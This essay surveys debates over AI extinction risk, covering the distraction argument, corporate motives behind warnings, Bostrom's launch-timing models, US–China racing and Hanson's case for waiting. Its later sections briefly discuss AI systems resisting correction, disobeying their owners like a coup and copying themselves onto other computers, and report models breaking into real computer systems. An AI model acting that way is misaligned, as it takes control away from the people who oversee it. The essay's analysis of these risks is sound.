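The moral case for dealing with present harms is strong. A man jailed because software misidentified his face has a claim on lawmakers that doesn't depend on any forecast. But his claim would be just as strong if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. To establish that talk of extinction is a distraction, critics need to show that it reduces the attention or help he gets.

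### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, using articles and interviews in which critics had made it. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the group is not neutral. Their version, slightly shortened, follows.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
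   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate the public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation;
   - AI companies steer discussion towards future risks;
   - politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

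The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues think neither is well supported. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction, and it would account for both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in policy debates, as they are in many rich industries, although tobacco and energy executives usually used their influence to play risks down. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about risks, which would be hard to reconcile with a plan to frighten regulators. Present harms have still received attention. Google took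 its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 because it produced historically inaccurate pictures, and California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems while vetoing one about catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise because more attention to one subject doesn't always mean less for another. A law that makes companies test their models could catch both biased models and dangerous ones. They concede there may be some distraction. Someone worried about bias might want developers to spend their effort on cleaning up training data, while someone worried about loss of control might think this useless.

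Most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, but the effects involving executives are easier to believe after September 2026. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that President Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House on 29 September. This is close to what the argument describes, with executives at the centre of policy and few binding rules. The evidence that talk of extinction led to this outcome is still weak, because Trump had recently called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Fear of extinction is therefore unlikely to be why he preferred voluntary standards.

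### Does reading about extinction lower concern for other harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument on individuals. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

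Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the New York Times.

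Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third study used all three measures.

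The frightening headlines worked as intended. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows what the same headlines did to ratings of immediate harms. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance, after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. (Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 in advance.)

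| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
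| Impact if they happened | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are increases, though only the first is clearly more than chance. The other is a drop of 0.42 points in the second study, which is what we would expect if the distraction argument were right. The drop is plausible, because biased hiring software may seem less serious to someone who has just read about human extinction. But it narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance after correction, and it did not reappear in the larger third study.

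People in every group of the third study thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. The alarm in September 2026 does not seem to have changed this view much, since protecting workers still ranked about as high as keeping AI under human control in the AP-NORC poll that October.

### Worry is free, but hearings are not

Participants in these experiments could give every danger a ten, but institutions have to divide limited time and money. If a newspaper has two reporters on AI and both spend September on Jacob Coxon's resignation, neither is investigating the software in welfare offices, even if readers care about it as much as ever. A foundation with a fixed budget for AI grants has the same problem. Hoes and Gilardi measured what people thought immediately after reading five headlines, so we can learn very little from their results about how editors,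 legislators and funders divide their time and money over several years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

It is not obvious what would count as distraction in an institution, because the share of its attention that goes to present harms can fall while the total rises. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds 10 hearings a year on AI, all about present harms, and public alarm then leads it to hold 25, of which 12 are about extinction. The share devoted to present harms has fallen from 100% to 52%, but the number of hearings about them has risen from 10 to 13.

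There is little good evidence of either kind. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis which found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, and that organisations working on it still received funding. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the opposing complaint that groups concerned with existential risk have been better at recruiting students and placing people in influential positions, and notes that those groups dispute the imbalance. It also says that companies had fired some people for raising concerns about present harms and later invested heavily in alignment. Those people faced real competition for resources, regardless of what the surveys show about the public.

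### Why a company might frighten people about its own product

One version of the second argument is that fear works as advertising, because people will assume that a product powerful enough to destroy humanity can also do routine office work. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) gives an example from the system card for GPT-4. System cards are documents that companies publish voluntarily to describe a model's training and faults. OpenAI's account of one alarming episode left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped to produce it. The article calls such stories "the best advertising money can't buy".

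In another version of this view, companies create fear on purpose as a distraction. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender told the BBC that companies were saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental damage and exploited labour. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) finds the timing of the September warnings suspicious because they came as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

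In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru says AI executives' coded message is that AI will bring utopia if they, the good guys, control it, and an apocalypse if anybody else does. She connects the warnings with the companies' plans to sell shares and win defence contracts. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says executives are lobbying to police themselves so that courts won't hold them liable under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, which means that regulation ends up serving the industry it is supposed to restrain.

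In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect in October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of debate for years, helped by old stories about thinking machines and a public reluctant to question technologists. He complains that reporters treated Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger as authorities because they worked on the technology, and hardly asked where their ideas came from. His argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. He thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, so successfully that the men now seem to believe it. He therefore thinks critics should challenge the framing instead of arguing over percentages. But a government deciding whether to restrict AI still has to ask how likely the danger is, whoever first described it.

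### Independent experts and early warnings

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander calls stories that attribute the warnings to corporate motives "clearly false". He points out that many of the people giving the warnings have no company to promote. Most of the researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, which found widespread concern, were academics. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton both began warning the public in 2023. Hinton is a weaker example than Alexander suggests, since he worked at Google until he resigned to give his warnings. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

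Others risked money to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Alexander's second piece of evidence is about timing. In October 2013 Dario Amodei, who did not then work in technology, took part in a debate about superintelligence and human survival, the record of which runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. That year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money.

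So Amodei's call for pacing in 2026 closely resembles what he wanted nine years earlier, when he had no company to protect. Gebru's recollections also support Alexander's argument. She recalls that when she asked Elon Musk in 2015 why AI worried him more than climate change, he said only AI could kill every human.

This is convincing evidence against the idea that executives invented the danger to sell shares. It is much weaker evidence against Ball and Lennard, because Ball already assumes the executives are sincere and Lennard says the warnings are convenient whatever the executives believe. Gebru and colleagues would also question the academics' independence, because they regard many of them as financially dependent on Silicon Valley. There is some truth in that, but it is hard to see what could make a worried expert independent if holding an academic post, leaving a company and giving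 up shares all fail to do so.

Alexander adds that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Lennard herself notes that AI shares fell during the September warnings, and Swoboda and colleagues expect frightened politicians to regulate more. Both sides compare AI companies with the tobacco industry. Swoboda and colleagues say that executives normally deny their product is dangerous, as tobacco executives did, so AI executives who do the opposite are probably not following a commercial strategy. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, thinks they are following a different one. Cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer scientific findings by calling for more research, whereas AI companies, in Kayser-Bril's view, flood the debate with possible future risks.

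Kayser-Bril's theory makes most sense for warnings about products that don't exist yet. A company risks lawsuits if it admits that its chatbot libels people, but it admits to no wrongdoing by saying that some later model might end civilisation. The theory fits less well with OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements in summer 2026 that their models had broken into real computer systems, because those were embarrassing admissions about products the companies had already built.

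### Sincere and profitable at once

Economists use the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who believe in a rule and people who make money from it. In the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans removed legal competition. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. In this comparison the advocates are sincere, but there is still reason to examine the rules they want, because others may profit from them.

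Rules can favour large companies without anyone intending it. If every developer had to pay $5 million a year for a safety audit, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $5 billion and half for a start-up with $10 million. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already making AI less transparent and more concentrated. Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits on who may have powerful models to have the same effects.

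This depends on how legislators write the rule. They can exempt small developers, for example by regulating only the largest models. California's vetoed bill focused on such models, and one of the governor's objections was the burden on the state's AI companies. A rule that imposes costs only on the largest companies is poor evidence that those companies have captured the regulatory process.

Critics who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture disagree about what the companies want. Some say they want strict rules that only they can afford to follow, while Gebru says they want to avoid rules and police themselves. Each claim could be true of different companies, or both could be true of one company that welcomes weak standards it helped to write. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) calls Amodei's September proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no sign that Anthropic was slowing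 down, though he notes that Amodei has also asked the government to regulate the industry. In November, Anthropic decided to postpone training its next model, which partly answers Legum's criticism.

Gebru's remark about the good guys has better support than the rest of the capture charge, and some of that support comes from Alexander. In *Against SURA* (2026), he says he would prefer a global pause. If that fails, his backup plan is for companies that take alignment seriously to be as far ahead of the others as possible, so that they can use their lead for safety research just before superintelligence arrives. He has reasons for this that are unrelated to the companies' finances, but it is still very useful to those companies when their critics believe they should win.

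### The same charge in reverse

Warnings about regulatory capture can also serve companies. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a LessWrong post, describes companies that give such warnings to stop regulation altogether, a tactic that works best on people who already distrust big business.

Tyler Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) argues that something like this happened after Coxon resigned. With the help of AI tools, Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from X and identified dozens of accounts that were attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted the attacks into nine types, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more frequent immediately after the resignation. He found that some of the most active accounts belonged to people connected with the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen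 Horowitz, and political groups close to the industry, including Leading the Future. Marcus, who rejects Coxon's forecast, also saw people spreading lies about Coxon's career.

Johnston founded the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, and he acknowledges that well-funded organisations are also spreading the message about AI risk. His data show who posted and when, but they don't show that anyone coordinated the posts or paid for them, because sincere opponents would probably also post much more after a major news story. Because he searched for particular attacks, the results can't show what share of the whole debate came from these accounts. He also found several prominent critics with no known ties to the industry, including some on the left who think the safety warnings are corporate hype.

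### When motives matter

A speaker's motive matters when people have to take a claim on trust, but not when they can check the reasoning themselves. Hubinger did not show how he reached his estimate of the chance of extinction, so anyone who adopts it is relying on his judgement and honesty. The claim that a machine can't achieve its goal while switched off is different, because a reader can check it without knowing who made it or who paid them.

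Motives matter a good deal for testimony. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A company with nothing to gain from fear would issue a warning in 80% of the cases where a model was dangerous and 10% of the cases where it was safe. After such a warning, the probability of danger should be

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 67%

Now suppose that fear sells, so the company issues a warning 80% of the time whether or not the model is dangerous. The probability becomes

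(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 20%

Proving that a company profits from fear can discredit its warning, but it can't make the danger any less likely than it seemed before the company spoke. If the probability seemed to be 20% then, it is still 20% once the warning is discounted. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) allows for this by describing a camp of people who think both that the executives may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone.

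By the same reasoning, people should give more weight to statements that cost the speaker something, such as Kokotajlo's, and less to reassurance from those who profit by it, whether they invest in AI or run an AI company.

Insiders' views deserve some weight because they know things that outsiders don't. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the leading laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on later models months in advance. But Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. He may be right about their predictions for society, on which a programmer has no special knowledge, but his argument is weaker for questions about how an unreleased model behaved in a test.

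Two proposals would each let people outside the AI companies check some of the claims that they must now take on trust. Gebru and colleagues asked in 2023 for laws that would make companies disclose how they build their models, and Amodei proposed in 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The proposals differ over who would enforce them and who would see the results.

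## The view that delay would cost more than the risk

Letting outsiders check AI companies' claims would slow the companies down at least a little. Some people think slowing AI would do more harm than pressing ahead, even if they accept that AI could go badly wrong.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made an early popular case for this view in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called developing AI a moral obligation, because it would make people healthier, better educated and richer. He thought the greatest risk was that China would come to dominate AI while the West held back. He also pointed out that people had panicked about many earlier technologies, including electric light, cars and radio.

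American politicians made the last two arguments in September 2026. Vice President JD Vance told reporters on 14 September that AI companies' requests for regulation felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (IANS, 2026) reports that he wanted to regulate "smartly" and keep the United States ahead of China. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) adds that Vance didn't think Americans should be scared of anything, and that President Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

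Two weeks later Vance said that a machine takeover like the one in the *Terminator* films is "just not gonna happen", but IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) shows that he did not dismiss all risk or all regulation. He called hacking the most obvious danger of the leading models and said careful rules could make people safer. He wanted to rely first on competition and existing product liability law, and to add more rules if those failed. Like Pinker's proposal, this would do little about an irreversible failure.

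### Lives and wealth lost by waiting

If advanced AI would add one percentage point to annual economic growth, postponing it by a year would leave the world about 1% poorer in every later year. Few people would accept a noticeable chance of extinction to avoid that loss, so the case for speed is much stronger when it is based on saving lives. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing.

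In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, who came up with the paper-clip maker thought experiment, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He counts only the interests of people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He had already noted in his 2014 book that this view favours speed, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book.

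His simplest model has two options: launch superintelligence immediately, or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%. People would then live for another 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

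(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The tolerable risk is so high because the life people could gain is 35 times as long as the one they would be giving up, so a one-in-35 chance of gaining it breaks even. The limit depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, the right-hand side would still be 40 but the 1,400 would become 60, and the limit would fall to 33%.

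### Discounting, diminishing value and a pause

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. Many people care less about benefits the further away they are, so he discounts future years by 3% a year. He also allows for life being better after superintelligence, and for extra years being worth less the longer someone already has to live. Ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. With the exponent he takes from health economics, 0.74, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much (35^0.74).

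Bostrom also considers what happens if people wait while safety research reduces the risk. The table assumes that research cuts the risk by 10% of its current level each year. The waiting times and the first now-or-never limit are Bostrom's, and the other limits follow from his figures.

| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
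|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discounting, life afterwards twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting alone more than halves the highest tolerable risk, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much. But even with all the adjustments in the last row, the best time to launch is when there is still roughly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. This is because the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during a year's delay. When the risk of launching is 50%, a year of research lowers it by five percentage points, which is well worth the wait. At around 20%, it lowers the risk by only two points, and waiting stops being worthwhile. If research halved the risk every year, the best time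 to launch would be when the risk was about 4%.

Bostrom's allowance for diminishing value is also quite small. Someone with these preferences would accept a 40% chance of dying today in return for a 60% chance of doubling their remaining years. If they also discounted future years at 3%, they would still accept a 17% chance of dying for the same doubling. Most people would probably refuse both gambles.

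Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes available, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, and 5% or less after that. If it starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is about

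20% × 0.3^0.3 × 0.75 ≈ 10%

In many scenarios, Bostrom finds it best to reach AGI sooner than planned and then pause before deploying it widely, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This depends on someone being able to stop when competition is most intense. Bostrom himself says the leading developer is a few months ahead, so it could not pause for 1.3 years without losing its lead unless its rivals paused too.

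Bostrom is concerned about the risk. He spent much of his career warning about it, and nothing in the paper implies that it is small. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted on LessWrong, he emphasises that other important factors would affect the best timing, and he tells a commenter that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. But the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom argues in *Full speed ahead!* that such caveats let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that politicians might take literally.

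### What the calculation leaves out

Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, and the calculation gives them no weight. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) instead takes humanity's survival as the goal. Individual deaths then no longer count against waiting, and the only reason to hurry is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year, the risk from AI starts at 20%, and research cuts it by 10% a year. The best wait is then about 29 years, by which time the risk from AI is about 1%. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, Bostrom's basic version gives eight months. So two people who agree on every fact about AI can disagree by decades about when to build it. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

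Ordinary medical research, or useful AI that is much less capable than superintelligence, might also slow ageing and let people live much longer. Bostrom accepts that the prospect of such a breakthrough could make it reasonable to wait 50 years, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is. If people could expect 100 more years of life without superintelligence, the now-or-never limit would fall only from 97% to 93% when all years count equally, but from 44% to 23% with 3% discounting. The simple model also assumes that death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives. If treatments took 20 years to test and distribute, many of the people the model counts as saved would die before getting them.

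Bostrom's x covers only the death of everyone. He points out that a misaligned superintelligence might spare people, in which case the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than 97%. But this would treat centuries of life under uncorrectable machines as a success, unless the calculation also assigned those years a lower quality.

Even people who thought only of themselves would also disagree about the gamble. With 3% discounting, someone with eight years left should accept a risk of up to 80%, but someone with 60 years left should accept only up to 34%. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry. Since one launch would decide for everybody, Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent first. He objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and doubts that most people would risk an AI catastrophe at all for the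 chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom could reply that nobody asks the dying to consent to a delay. But in a Quinnipiac poll, about three quarters of US adults said AI companies should slow down or stop, so there is no sign of a majority for hurrying, at least in the United States.

### Would a race make anyone safer?

The argument from rivalry depends only on the belief that a slowdown would let a hostile country get ahead, not on hopes of long lives or cured diseases. The day after Vance's September remarks, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, replied to this kind of argument in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), saying that the United States could make AI safer without losing the race to China. He is probably right about rules that delay development by a few weeks, but not necessarily about a delay of several years.

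This example uses invented numbers to show when racing makes sense. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone if the country that builds it hurries, and a 5% chance if the United States and China both take their time. A country that hurries while its rival waits is sure to finish first. If both hurry or both wait, each has an even chance of finishing first. A safe American win scores 1 and a catastrophe scores 0. The last two columns show the average score for the United States if it values a safe Chinese win at 0.8 or at 0.5.

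| United States | China | Chance of catastrophe | Score if losing is worth 0.8 | Score if losing is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurries | Hurries | 20% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Hurries | Waits | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Waits | Hurries | 20% | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Waits | Waits | 5% | 0.86 | 0.71 |

If China hurries, the United States does better by hurrying too, so Vance's worry about slowing down alone is reasonable. But both countries do better if both wait than if both hurry, which is a reason to seek an agreement. If losing is worth 0.8, neither country gains by breaking that agreement. If losing is worth only 0.5, each is tempted to cheat, and the agreement needs inspectors who can catch cheating early. People who describe a Chinese lead as a disaster make such an agreement harder to keep, because they raise the reward for breaking it.

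In this example, hurrying improves a country's chance of being ahead if things go well, but it never makes a catastrophe less likely. Racing could reduce the danger if the more careful side used a large lead to pause and work on safety, as in Alexander's backup plan. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive, since it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But in a close race nobody has much of a lead, and the winner could still lose control of its own system.

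A badly designed pause could also make things worse. Bostrom lists several ways this might happen:

- Research moves to less cooperative countries, secret programmes or the armed forces.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so AI advances explosively when it ends.
- Governments build an apparatus of control to enforce the pause, and keep it.

He also describes a more limited option for two countries with nearly equal AI capabilities. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that their biggest AI data centres were idle. This would still require a degree of trust the two governments may not have, but it would answer the objection that only one side would slow down.

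### Which past panics are comparable?

Andreessen's examples show that people often fear new technology too much. Fear can also be deadly, as when opposition to nuclear power kept coal plants running and smoke from those plants killed people who would probably have lived if reactors had supplied the power. But some of his examples are less comforting than they look. Cars kill more than a million people a year, and they would kill many more without the licences, seat belts and crash tests that governments introduced because people worried.

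A list of past panics leaves out the warnings that turned out to be right. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in 1925, but at least one country still sold it for cars until 2021, and it damaged children's brains. Warnings that succeed in preventing harm are also easy to mistake for false alarms. In 1974 chemists warned that gases in fridges and spray cans would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the phase-out worked.

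Delay does not always turn into a ban, either. In 1974 biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions, then resumed the work. The biotechnology industry grew out of that work.

Even a complete record would be weak evidence about extinction. If none of 100 important technologies has wiped out humanity, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the risk from the next one at about 3%. The true limit could be higher, because nobody would be alive to record an extinction. The rule also applies only if AI is a typical technology, but the fear is about a system that can act by itself and resist correction, which electric light and radio couldn't do. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses are closer comparisons, because both could kill on a vast scale and viruses can spread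 without human help. Governments have heavily restricted both, so the record of these technologies can't show that restrictions are unnecessary.

Vance more recently likened the excitement over AI and the attempts to regulate it to the official response to COVID-19, according to Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026). The comparison works better as a warning that governments can respond badly to a real danger than as evidence that the danger is imaginary, since the virus killed millions of people.

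## The view that it is too early to act

Someone can accept that advanced AI may one day be dangerous, and have no wish to hurry it, but still think that most work on the danger should wait. The economist Robin Hanson has argued this since the late 2000s, when he debated the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known people warning of extinction from AI. Hanson gave his reasons in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, and in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He expects AI to become a large part of the world and to deserve a good deal of effort when it does, but he doubts that anyone should make that effort far in advance.

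### Hanson's case for waiting

People will know more about AI later, and they can invest whatever they don't spend on AI safety now. At a return of 5% a year, money grows about 130-fold in a century, so a small budget today could become a very large one by the time the problem arrives.

Hanson argues that people who work on a problem too early might know very little about it. If people in the year 1000 had tried to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy, they could have done nothing useful, and founding an academic field to study nuclear war would have been absurd. He thinks people should build up a field only shortly before they need it.

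He also thinks that useful work on future failures nearly always starts from a concrete design. Engineers planning a nuclear power station go through everything that could break, alone or in pairs, and change the plans to prevent the worst combinations. Hanson accepts this kind of anticipation, even though most of those failures never happen, because the engineers have a particular plan to examine. Most things also go wrong on a small scale first. A car crash kills few people, and safety experts can study real crashes instead of imagining them. He accepts some exceptions, such as weapons that two countries would do better to ban before either builds them, but he is sceptical that AI will produce many.

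In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson said the right number of people working on AI risk is never zero, because somebody has to keep checking whether it is time to act. He thought a dozen might be enough, or perhaps 100, and suggested a tracking system that would show when AI was getting close. He objected more to how much the subject occupied the few people who think seriously about the long-term future. He would have liked them to read a book with 20 chapters on different futures, only one of them about AI risk. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, a LessWrong post, asks what the other 19 could be about, since its author expects that either technological development will halt forever or AI will become central to everything people do. This is a little hasty, because a war or a pandemic could come first. But in 2026 it would be hard to write a believable chapter about 2050 without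 AI.

### Small steps and sudden leaps

Hanson expects people to have time to react because technology usually improves in many small steps. He calls progress "lumpy" when it comes in a few large ones. In the most extreme case, a scenario called "foom" that he debated with Yudkowsky, the world has only weak, familiar computers until one system suddenly becomes intelligent enough to overpower everyone. Hanson agrees that if this were likely, people would have to prepare early, since they couldn't predict when it would happen and couldn't do much afterwards.

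He uses an example to show how much depends on lumpiness. Suppose the average forecast for human-level AI is 200 years away. If it comes in a single leap that is equally likely in any year, the chance is 0.5% next year and about 5% over the next decade, which is enough to justify starting work. If it needs thousands of small advances instead, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, and the date might move by only 10% either way, to between 180 and 220 years from now. Nobody alive today would then need to prepare for it.

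Hanson gives several kinds of evidence that progress is not very lumpy. In every academic field, the most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. The best locomotives have improved somewhat unevenly since about 1800, but the biggest jumps account for little of the total improvement. AlphaGo, the program that beat a top human Go player in 2016, looked like a leap when people plotted the strength of Go programs against time, but it was on trend when they plotted it against computing power. Like Pinker, Hanson thinks that intelligence consists mostly of many specialised tools, so he expects no single discovery to improve all of it at once.

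The LessWrong reply notes that citations are spread just as widely in mathematics, yet nobody knew how close a proof of the Poincaré conjecture was until Grigori Perelman announced one in 2002. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was a similar surprise. So citation counts can't rule out a sudden advance by a small private group. Hanson can answer that proving one theorem didn't put Perelman ahead in mathematics as a whole, and that jumps in narrow subjects average out over something as broad as mental work. Language models don't fit this answer well, because one basic training method improved many different skills together. But their progress has come through a long series of models, and rivals can match the best of them within months, so Hanson has been mostly right so far that no single system would leap far ahead.

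But small steps can follow one another quickly. In the scenario Hanson described in 2022, AI improves no faster than customers can usefully apply it. That no longer looks right, since many organisations are years behind what current models can do. Let T be the time between the first system that gives a clear warning and the first that could cause a catastrophe. Let k be how many times more capable the second system is, on some measure that has units, such as the length of the tasks it can complete, and let d be the time capability takes to double. Then

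T = d × log₂ k

If k is 8, three doublings separate the two systems. People then have 15 years to act on the warning if the doubling time is five years, but one year if it is four months, even though progress is equally smooth in both cases.

Many people who expect gradual progress are worried for this kind of reason. A commenter on *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk* complained that Hanson hadn't engaged with such people, such as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His change of mind shows that a person can reject foom without thinking it is too early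 to act.

### Firing a disobedient machine

Hanson thinks ordinary institutions will handle most failures, because he expects AI systems to take over roles that people already fill. People mostly harm one another in roles such as employer, landlord, criminal or soldier, and competition limits the harm. A tenant can leave a bad landlord, and an army has to contend with other armies. Hanson expects an AI in one of these roles to have AI rivals, and the people who deal with it to have AI advisers. He adds that firms and governments are already far more intelligent than any individual, and that people don't seem much worse off for it.

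Hanson gives the example of an AI that schedules cars for a taxi firm. If it stops sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm will soon notice and can replace it. An AI that runs a whole firm or army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. Hanson compares this to a coup, in which managers or generals stop obeying the people they work for, and thinks the usual protections against coups are mostly good enough. He also argues that one owner's loss of control rarely threatens anyone else. Where it does, as with planes and nuclear power stations, the law can hold the owner liable, and insurance can make sure there is money to pay the victims.

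The agency problem is economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest. Hanson took Christiano to be arguing that very intelligent machines would make this problem much worse, and replied that research on it doesn't find that it is worse when agents are clever. Christiano said this wasn't his argument. The research is about people, who need wages, can go to prison and can't copy themselves onto another company's computers, so it may not tell us much about machines.

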